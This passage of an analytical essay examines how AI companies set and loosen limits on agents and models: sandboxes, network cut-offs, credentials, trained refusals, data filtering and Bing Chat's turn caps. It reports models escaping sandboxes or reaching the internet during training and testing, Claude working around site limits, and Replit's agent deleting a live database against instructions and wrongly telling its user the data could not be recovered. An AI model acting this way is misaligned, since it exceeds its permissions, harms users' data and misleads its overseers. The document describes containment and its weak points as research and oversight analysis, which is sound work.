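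Anthropic's assessment is reasonable for the code that the agent writes, which is still behind the same barrier. But the original design had another advantage, which Anthropic itself had pointed out. Claude Code can run a blocked command outside its sandbox as an exception, but nothing in the first version of Cowork had the authority to grant one. Moving the loop outside doesn't by itself create an exception, but it would make one easier to add later.

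The change to the local servers probably matters more. A server running on the real computer can use whatever access the user's account gives it, unrestricted by the virtual machine, so the agent can call the server to affect files or databases outside the shared folder. The added risk depends on which servers a customer installs. Anthropic's article gives no test results for either change.

Moving the servers was a rollback under the definition used here because the virtual machine restricted less afterward. The product sometimes failed to start and didn't work with some tools, partly because of the isolation. Engineers kept the part of the barrier they considered most important and removed the parts that caused trouble. This didn't require anyone to demand weaker security.

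Some security teams also objected to the virtual machine because the monitoring software that many companies install on their employees' computers couldn't see what was happening inside Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A customer could therefore ask for weaker isolation to supervise the agent better. Such a request would be harder to dismiss than one from a user who just wants fewer restrictions.

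### OpenAI takes training offline

Under pressure, OpenAI has also tightened a network limit on models it was still training and testing, though not on the agents it sells.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The following month, OpenAI introduced stronger sandboxes and separated more of its research systems from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that these changes were meant to prevent a single security failure from giving a model unauthorised access, and that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on hold.

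These measures didn't prevent another incident. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured network service. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. It then removed live internet access from all training of its most capable models, which now search and browse a stored copy of the web.

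OpenAI had good reasons to put off cutting its AI training off from the internet. People at AI companies had recently described offline development as almost unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026). A stored copy of the web lacks new pages and can't respond to a model as a live website would. The separation is still incomplete because some tests need outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

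OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes testing containment at scale by having teams of the company's strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of some virtual machines and ways to pass signals between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and sent corrections to the makers of the underlying software. Constantin reports that the agents found no easy escape that OpenAI's monitoring would have missed, although the company expects future models to find new flaws.

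The restriction was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. By then, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. Staff could also order a halt to a research job, which would stop the model's output within 35 seconds.

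OpenAI's incentives were different from those with Codex. Codex customers wanted internet access and could see its benefits immediately, but no customer was asking for a live connection during training. Another incident could also have harmed outsiders and exposed OpenAI to legal claims. The main drawback was slower research, which still matters commercially if rivals keep going at full speed.

Anthropic reduced part of that competitive disadvantage by taking a similar step on 9 October. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. The decision covered evaluations, so it doesn't show that Anthropic accepted the same disadvantage in training.

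It is too early to say whether OpenAI's restriction will last. OpenAI says it will remain until better safeguards are in place, but OpenAI will also decide when those safeguards are good enough. Building an offline version of the web took a lot of work, but reconnecting the training systems might take much less. The new barriers make it harder for a model to get out without permission, but they do less to stop OpenAI's management from giving permission.

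### Limits on tools and credentials

A sandbox can stop an agent from contacting a service, but it usually can't control everything the agent does with a service it is allowed to use. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a weakness in Cowork. The agent needed access to Anthropic's servers, and malicious instructions could make it use that access to send a user's files to somebody else's account. Anthropic added a check that accepts only requests made with the current session's credentials.

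Anthropic now treats each approved domain as permission to use every function available there. The same reasoning applies to Codex's list of common domains, which includes github.com, where an agent can download code and, with suitable credentials, publish it. Customers can reduce the risk by blocking requests that send data or by limiting the credentials they give the agent.

The simplest such limit is read-only access. If an agent only needs to answer questions about a company's sales, an administrator can give it a database account that can't change any records. The database will reject a deletion even if the agent requests one. Anthropic says that companies can use an agent with this access far more widely than one that can alter a live database, so the limit can help sell the product. Read-only access doesn't protect confidential records from an agent that can read them and send them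 elsewhere.

Read-only rules in the scaffolding are weaker than read-only credentials. OpenAI lets Codex run certain commands for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub without asking its staff for approval, and the rule identifies those commands by how they begin. GitHub's servers would reject any attempt to change the code using a read-only credential, however the agent had written the command.

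A credential can also be limited to one task. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud and needs to save code to GitHub, the process described by Anthropic works as follows:

1. The program in the sandbox sends the code to a proxy, along with a credential that works only with that proxy.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request. For instance, it can make sure that the agent is saving code only to the branch, or separate version of the project, that the user selected.
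3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the user's real GitHub credential and sends the request on.

The real credential never enters the sandbox, so malicious code inside can't steal it and use it from another computer. Cowork similarly gives each session a limited credential that Anthropic can cancel without cancelling the user's own access. Anthropic still controls the checks in both cases, so it could loosen them in a later release.

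Deciding what access a task needs can be tedious, and people who find it tedious tend to grant too much. MiniScope, one of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review, uses a mathematical solver to find the smallest set of privileges the agent needs. Twelve of the systems try to reduce users' effort. Of those twelve, five also enforce their rules without relying on AI judgement and two have formally defined policies, but none does both. A company choosing one of the 21 systems would have to accept either more work for its staff or weaker assurance about the limits.

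Spending caps protect money in much the same way. If a company gives a purchasing agent a payment card with a total limit of $200, the card issuer will decline any payment that would exceed it, so a mistaken agent can lose no more than $200 through the card. A $200 limit on each payment would offer much less protection, because the agent could make ten payments of $150. Companies can also cap spending on computing. Michael and Roesner include attacks that waste a user's money or AI usage allowance among the threats that deserve more attention.

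### Replit separates its databases

Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps for its customers, added a limit on database access after a widely reported failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with the agent and had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

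Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that such a deletion should never be possible. He said Replit had started to automatically separate development databases, which are used to build and test an app, from production databases, which hold the data the app's users depend on. Software teams had kept the two apart long before AI agents existed.

Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent obeying it. With separate databases, Replit can give the agent credentials that work only on the development copy. The agent may still misunderstand an instruction or delete everything it can reach, but the live records will survive. The user can inspect the result before publishing a new version of the app. The separation gives less protection if the user publishes a harmful change without noticing.

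In this case commercial pressure favoured a stricter limit. The deletion was easy to understand, it affected a well-known customer, and potential business customers could imagine losing their own data. Separating the databases also let the agent keep doing most of its ordinary work. The pressure could reverse if many customers wanted the agent to repair live data directly. Replit controls both the agent and the databases it hosts, so it could restore that access without anyone else's consent.

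### When another organisation controls the limit

A developer has less power over a limit enforced by another organisation. Suppose a bank requires a second employee to approve every transfer above $10,000. A company that makes a finance agent can't remove this rule to win a customer, because the bank's servers will reject any such transfer without the second approval. The company would have to persuade the bank, which has its own legal duties and may gain nothing from the sale. In Tsebelis's terms, the bank is a veto player whose aims differ from the developer's.

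When a customer asks for an exception, the developer's sales staff can also give a convincing and truthful answer that the decision isn't theirs, like the driver in Schelling's example who can't unlock the truck. The customer may still be able to change the rule by asking the bank. An outside limit therefore protects well against the developer's commercial interests, but not necessarily against the customer's.

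The outside organisation also has commercial interests, and may loosen its rules to attract more agents to its service. It may also enforce the rules badly. AC4A, another system in the review, relies on toolmakers' functions to check whether an action is allowed. Michael and Roesner don't count this as predictable enforcement, because a toolmaker could use an AI model to make the decision.

An agent can sometimes reach the same service by a route with fewer limits. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action covered by its permission settings, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the requests off. In agent mode, ChatGPT operated a web browser on a remote computer, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser. ChatGPT could use Gmail in it without the approval that chat mode would have required. An agent in a logged-in browser can look much like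 the account's owner to a website, so a restriction on a special connection for agents may not apply.

A remote tool runs on someone else's servers, so its owner can change the code at any time, even after a customer has approved the tool. A customer who installs a tool on a local computer can inspect its code and keep using the same version. For example, a company might allow its agent to use a remote invoicing tool that only looks up invoices. If the provider later adds the ability to email invoices to clients, the old approval may cover the new function.

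The provider may have made this change to please its other customers, without meaning any harm. The change affects the company's agent as if somebody had widened its permissions, but the company's own settings have not changed. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its directory and advises customers to treat remote tools from elsewhere as untrusted. It suggests trying them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

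An initial test can't detect a change made six months later, so customers also need a way to withdraw access. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. A narrow credential offers some protection in the meantime. If the company has given the invoicing tool read-only access to its accounts, a new version of the tool still can't alter them, though it could send out whatever it can read.

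## Limits trained into model weights

Sandboxes, credentials and approval rules take effect when a model attempts an action. A developer can also train the model so that it rarely attempts the action or lacks the knowledge to carry it out. Only the developer and people who have downloaded the weights can undo that training.

### Three ways to train a limit

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. In post-training, the developer uses examples and feedback to turn the model into a useful assistant or agent.

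Developers train models to refuse requests during post-training. They gather requests that the model should decline, show it suitable replies or score its replies, and adjust the weights to make refusals more likely. Anthropic also has Claude criticise and revise its own answers using a set of written principles (Fortune, 2026). The knowledge needed to answer a refused request stays in the weights, so a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, can sometimes draw it out.

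Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge that a model already has. The developer trains the model on text about the unwanted subject and on text about subjects it should keep. This training disrupts how the model processes the unwanted subject and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than remove it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining.

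Data filtering avoids that problem. Before pretraining, the developer deletes documents about the unwanted subject from the training text, so the model gets little chance to learn about it.

A developer that kept a copy of the model from before refusal training or unlearning can return to that copy, test it and repeat any other training it still wants. If the developer instead filtered the knowledge out of the training data, no earlier copy of the model has it. To add it, the developer has to train on the missing documents, either by continuing with the finished model or by starting again. The developer may well still have those documents, since its own filter picked them out.

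Someone who downloads a model's weights can undo its refusal training or unlearning with negligible computation, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Earlier research found that further training on harmless text can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents may accidentally weaken a limit it wanted to keep.

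| Method | What the developer puts in | What changes in the model | What reversal costs the developer | What reversal costs someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Requests, with the replies the developer wants | Refusals become more likely; the knowledge stays | A return to an earlier copy, or another round of post-training | Very little |
| Unlearning | Text on subjects to suppress and subjects to keep | The model struggles to use knowledge that it mostly still has | A return to an earlier copy | Very little |
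| Data filtering | Pretraining text without the unwanted documents | The model never learns much of the subject | Further training on the removed documents | More, though still under $100 of computing in two published cases, plus the cost of finding suitable text |

Downloadable weights also give users control of the other layers. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the developer's classifiers and write a new system prompt. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers also keeps control of those layers, so its customers face a much firmer limit.

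### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject is hard to teach that subject later. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. For safety, they used fairly harmless biology knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

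The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so the extra computing is a weak reason to leave it out.

The team then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Because the filtered models were trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, a difference in their knowledge should come from the content of that text.

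On the standard multiple-choice test of that knowledge, a model could score 46% without it by always selecting the longest answer. The researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

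Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training safeguards had. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. This second result may be more useful to businesses that adapt downloaded models to their own work, since filtering survives such ordinary changes.

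The resistance looks much smaller against a determined person. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not a large amount of training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle, though not for a developer who already has the filtered-out documents. The researchers who built the test and its accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

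### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that one unwanted paragraph didn't mean losing the rest of its document. They tested this by filtering out medical content for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model performed as poorly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they deleted whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

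The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned originally, not how much harder the filter is to reverse. In a separate test of resistance to further training, token filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models responded better than unfiltered ones to refusal training on medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to refuse it.

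Besides filtering out text on a subject, a developer can train a model to be worse at it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text during pretraining, alongside normal training on filtered documents. With a one-billion-parameter model, an outsider would need over 20 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. Twenty times a $100 computing bill is still only $2,000. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and subjects, but it suggests that these methods are far from making retraining expensive enough to deter a well-funded group.

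Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering had a stronger effect on the larger models. On one test, scaling up to the largest size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance also cost more for larger models, but still only about $80 in computing for the largest.

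Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered Deep Ignorance model's advantage could vanish or even reverse after a preparatory step that took little compute and left the model's answers unchanged. They tested a short burst of training with three repetitions, so the finding may not carry over to longer attempts. Still, it casts some doubt on the original experiment, and developers shouldn't treat the tenfold advantage reported there as a fixed property of filtering.

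Filtering fairly consistently did better than unlearning and refusal training in these experiments. None of the results gives a developer good grounds to promise that a limit will last once the weights are public. All the models tested were far smaller than the ones companies now sell as agents.

### Knowledge and permission

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but most limits on an agent concern what it is permitted to do. For example, a company may forbid an agent to send files outside the company. An agent that can email a report to a colleague already knows everything it needs to email the same report to a stranger. Deleting documents from its training data could not prevent the second action without also preventing the first.

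O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text. If they are right, developers have to rely on refusal training and similar methods for most agent permissions, and those are the easiest limits to reverse.

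Agents can also look up information that was filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use information they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with supplied text. An agent with a web browser can find such passages itself, so a developer that relies on filtering has a reason to restrict the agent's network access too. Loosening that restriction would weaken the protection filtering provides, even if the weights stayed the same.

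### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best commercial example of data filtering so far comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot noticed that the ability to find and exploit software flaws grew steadily during the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this growth to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

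Moonshot then compared two versions on an internal test that required writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the release version succeeded on 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

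The released model therefore failed on 19% of tasks, about twice the unrestricted model's 9.5%. But the rest of the training had raised the score by 57.5 points, and the removals reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so anyone who downloads the released model still gets a far more capable hacking tool than K3.

Moonshot also applied its filter late. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Deep Ignorance filtered its training text from the start. The late start may partly explain why Moonshot's removals had a modest effect, though general programming skill probably explains some of it too, since finding flaws in software draws on the same knowledge as fixing them.

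Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A limit defined this way rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Like Anthropic's revised pause commitment, it constrains the company less as competitors advance.

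It is unclear how much Moonshot gave up commercially. The company had kept the programming skills that most customers pay for, and it could point to the reduction when governments were worried about AI-assisted attacks. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware. A customer who wanted the missing 9.5 points would have had to ask Moonshot, which could have provided them without retraining because it had already built the unrestricted version for its comparison.

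### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

Most developers train a model to follow a few rules regardless of instructions and to adapt its other behaviour to the customer. A hospital and a children's games company, for example, need different things from the same model.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes how it wants its models to behave. It lists a few "hard constraints", actions that Claude should never take. besthub.dev's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution* counts seven, including helping to make weapons of mass destruction and attacking critical infrastructure. Anthropic explains that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore keeps them for the highest stakes and prefers to teach judgement elsewhere.

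OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can do so within whatever the developer allows, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Suppose a shop builds a customer service agent on one of these models and tells it not to give refunds above $50. A shopper shouldn't be able to talk the agent into refunding $80, but the shop can raise the limit to $500 by editing a sentence in the agent's instructions. Neither the shop nor the shopper should be able to get the agent to help attack a power station, because OpenAI sets that limit.

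People lower in this ranking cannot change a rule at the top, but Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and OpenAI its Spec, just as they can any other policy. The model's behaviour cannot be changed as quickly, because the model has to be trained on the new rule.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and changed some default behaviours. OpenAI said that its existing models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Whether a company loosens or tightens a document like this, its current models will go on behaving much as before until it retrains or replaces them, so users have to wait for any added protection.

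The word "never" in such a document also describes an aim, since training, like an instruction, can't rule an action out.

### Special versions and vetted customers

Customers who need something the main model refuses can sometimes get an exception without the developer changing the model for everybody. Security testers, for instance, write attack code to check their clients' defences. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let such customers apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, partly in response to security researchers' complaints about refusals. Anthropic said at launch that Claude Gov, its product for national security agencies, refuses less often when handling classified material.

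A developer can provide this looser access in several ways:

- It can leave the weights alone and relax the classifiers or instructions around them for approved accounts. This is quick and easy to reverse, but doesn't help if the weights themselves produce the refusal.
- It can train a separate version that refuses less, then host it only for approved customers.
- It can confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training and delete that part from the public version. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this gives the developer two models, one of which it can reserve for trusted users.
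- It can filter the knowledge out of the model and let trusted users' agents consult a restricted database instead, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer can then withdraw access without retraining anything.

These arrangements reduce the pressure to loosen the limit on the public model, which may last longer as a result. If a bank's security team can get what it needs through an application form, it has less reason to demand that OpenAI relax the rules for everyone, and OpenAI doesn't lose the sale. Vetting also has a safety advantage, because a request that is routine from a security firm can be alarming from an anonymous account.

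But they also move the important decision out of the weights. Once a looser version exists, the developer's main safeguard is its list of approved customers. Like a setting or a written policy, that list is much easier to change than the training it bypasses, and the developer can expand it in an afternoon. The developer might start with a few specialist firms and later admit any company with a business email address. Someone who tests only the public model would not detect the change.

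Promises about the main model may not cover specialised models. Anthropic writes that its constitution is for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is presumably one of them, so a hard constraint in the constitution isn't by itself a commitment about what Claude Gov will refuse. The versions that government users received did keep some trained limits, though. In the Pentagon dispute, the appeals court noted that Claude had more than once declined these users' tasks.

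### Every new model reopens the decision

The cost of retraining discourages a developer from removing a trained limit only until work starts on the next model. The developer has to pay to train that model with or without the limit, so dropping the limit adds little cost. It may even save the work of preparing the refusal examples or running the filter.

Unlike a setting, a trained limit also does not carry over to a new model trained from scratch. The developer must train in the refusals again and filter the new model's data to keep the same gaps in its knowledge. Companies often reuse their old examples and filters, which makes keeping a limit the easy choice. But those examples and filters still have to work on the new model, and a team rushing to match a rival has a reason to cut whatever slows it down or lowers a benchmark score.

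Frequent releases make this worse, by the same arithmetic as in the survival model. If each new model brings a 10% chance that the developer drops a particular limit, the limit has about a 73% chance of lasting three years with one release a year, and about a 28% chance with four. The 10% is invented, but four releases a year is a realistic pace. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by two government institutes, gives K3's release date.

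A developer can also add a limit when it releases a new model. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the joint evaluation found no safeguards against offensive use in K3. Moonshot introduced its data removals with the next model. Reconsidering a rule may also change little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line and judged them similar in practice. The recorded cases are too few to say whether developers more often loosen or tighten trained limits with a new model.

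A limit can also lose much of its effect while the developer keeps applying it. If Moonshot removes the same kinds of data from its next model, general improvements in programming may raise the hacking score again, as they probably helped to do between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The company could still truthfully say it had kept its safeguard. To keep hacking ability from rising, it would have to set a maximum score and strengthen the filter until each model scored below it, which would cost more with every release.

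K3's weights are downloadable, and nobody can recall the copies people have already saved, so the removals in K3.1 Pro restrict only those who choose the newer model. A developer that hosts its own models can retire an old one and move its customers to a stricter replacement. It can also move them to a looser one, even if they chose the original for its limits.

A company could reduce this problem by requiring every new model to pass its predecessor's refusal and capability tests before release. At least people inside the company would then see if a new model lacked one of the old limits. But the requirement would itself be a written policy, and the managers who want the new model out on time may be able to change it.

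## The documented rollbacks compared

Companies have loosened limits in five of the six layers, some within days and others after years. The table below lists eleven of these rollbacks. "None found" means that no answer turned up in public sources, though one may exist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

| Limit | Layer | Date set | Date loosened | Days between | Form of rollback | Stated reason | Later tightened? |
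|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat: 5 turns per conversation | Scaffolding | 17 February 2023 | 21 February 2023 (to 6 turns); 1 June 2023 (to 30) | 4; 104 | Higher threshold | Users wanted longer chats; quality had improved | Only by accident, and briefly |
| OpenAI: no military or warfare uses | Written policy | None found | 10 January 2024 | None found | Deletion, with a ban on certain harms left | Universal principles are easier to apply | None found |
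| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Written policy | 2018 | 4 February 2025 | More than 2,200 | Deletion | Global competition over AI | None found |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Written policy | 2023 | February 2026 | More than 760 | Deletion, with a conditional delay in its place | Ambiguous thresholds; slow governments; strictest terms hard to meet alone | None found |
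| xAI: no release of a model that lies more than half the time | Written policy | August 2025 | One week later | 7 | Narrower reading | The model was for coding | None found |
| Grok: instructions without permission to be "politically incorrect" | System prompt | 11 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 4 | Return to an earlier text | None found | None found |
| Codex: no internet access during tasks | Scaffolding | 16 May 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 18 | Off switch | Installing software and running tests | Switch vanished for some users in June 2025; intent unclear |
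| Claude Code: approval for each command | Settings | At launch | March 2026 (optional); 14 August 2026 (default) | None found | Off switch, then a new default | Users had stopped reading the requests | Approval not restored, but classifier strengthened |
| Claude Cowork: whole agent inside a virtual machine | Scaffolding | January 2026 | None found | None found | Smaller scope | Reliability; some tools failed inside | None found |
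| OpenAI and Anthropic: refusal of some cybersecurity requests | Weights and classifiers | None found | None found | None found | Exception for vetted customers | Security testers need this work | None found |
| Claude Fable 5: hidden limits on help with frontier AI development | None found | 2026 | By 10 June 2026 | None found | Limit kept but made visible | "We made the wrong tradeoff" | None found |

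Some entries come from sources not yet mentioned. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's reasons for giving Codex internet access. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) gives the date of Cowork's launch, but Anthropic's account of moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine gives no date for the move. The Fable 5 row draws on *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) and on the company statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

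Which changes count as lifting a limit is partly a matter of judgement. In March 2026 Anthropic let Cowork operate the user's desktop when it had no other connection to a program, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). The table omits this change because Anthropic presented it as a new feature rather than the end of a restriction. Codex's internet access was also a new feature, but the table includes it because OpenAI had described the lack of a connection at launch under the heading "Secure execution". The table also omits the disputed readings of OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks.

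The written policies mostly lasted longer than the limits on products, partly because some of the products are new. Google's and Anthropic's pledges stood for years, while the limits on Bing Chat, Grok and Codex began to loosen within 18 days. xAI's one-week threshold is an exception to this pattern. Codex's cloud version was less than 570 days old at the start of December 2026, so none of its limits could yet have lasted as long as Google's pledge.

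### Bing Chat's cap on conversation length

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Bing Chat could search the web but did little else on a user's behalf, so it was barely an agent in the sense used here. Its cap still has the most clearly documented dates of any case in the table, because users could see the number change at each step.

The cap dealt with a weakness in how the chatbot handled long conversations. For each reply, the software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. In a long chat, the model sometimes failed to distinguish its own text from the user's messages and the search results, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, describes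 the bot telling a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". Microsoft had set no limit at launch. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported trouble in chats of 15 or more questions.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | How Microsoft made it known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Blog post |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Blog post |
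| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Product update |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | An executive's tweet |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | An executive's tweet, then release notes |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | An executive's tweet |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 | An executive's tweet |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | An executive's tweet and release notes |

A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that very long chats could confuse the model and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. About 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The post also said Microsoft would explore raising the caps as feedback came in. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the post to 17 February.

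The first increase came four days later. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that many users wanted longer chats back and that it was working on a responsible way to provide them. It didn't say that it had fixed the confusion. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media against the original cap.

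Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limit to eight turns per session without a blog post or press release, as Neowin reported in *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Shortly afterwards the limit fell back to six by mistake. Several people contacted a Microsoft executive, who apologised the next day, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*.

Microsoft gave quality as a reason for the first time when it raised the limit to ten turns. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, wrote that engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience" gave the company confidence to expand its testing (quoted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023)). His announcement of 15 turns, as reproduced in Endicott's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023), gave only the new numbers. Microsoft tried 20 turns over a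 weekend "to see how things go" before making the change permanent. By then it had also begun tagging text so that the model could track who had said what.

The 20-turn cap then stood until June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). Jordi Ribas, another vice president, called the increase to 30 "good news" (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Microsoft's accompanying *Bing Preview Release Notes* said that users could also resume old chats that had reached the earlier limit, but did not mention safety or accuracy.

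### Erosion or planned loosening

Microsoft had good reason to call this planned. It announced on the first day that the cap might rise, raised it in small steps, and tested at least one step before committing to it. It also worked on the fault that the cap was meant to contain. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a safety document last updated that April, lists the cap among the company's ways to reduce harm. According to the same document, Microsoft updated its automated measurements of harmful and unsupported answers whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

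However, Microsoft did not publish those measurements for 5, 10 or 30 turns, and never said what result would justify the next increase. The final cap was twice the length at which the company had first reported problems, so its safety depended on improvements that outsiders could not check. News that Bing used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, came in the same week as the increase to 15 turns. But Microsoft had been developing Bing with GPT-4 for months, so a better model probably doesn't explain the March increases.

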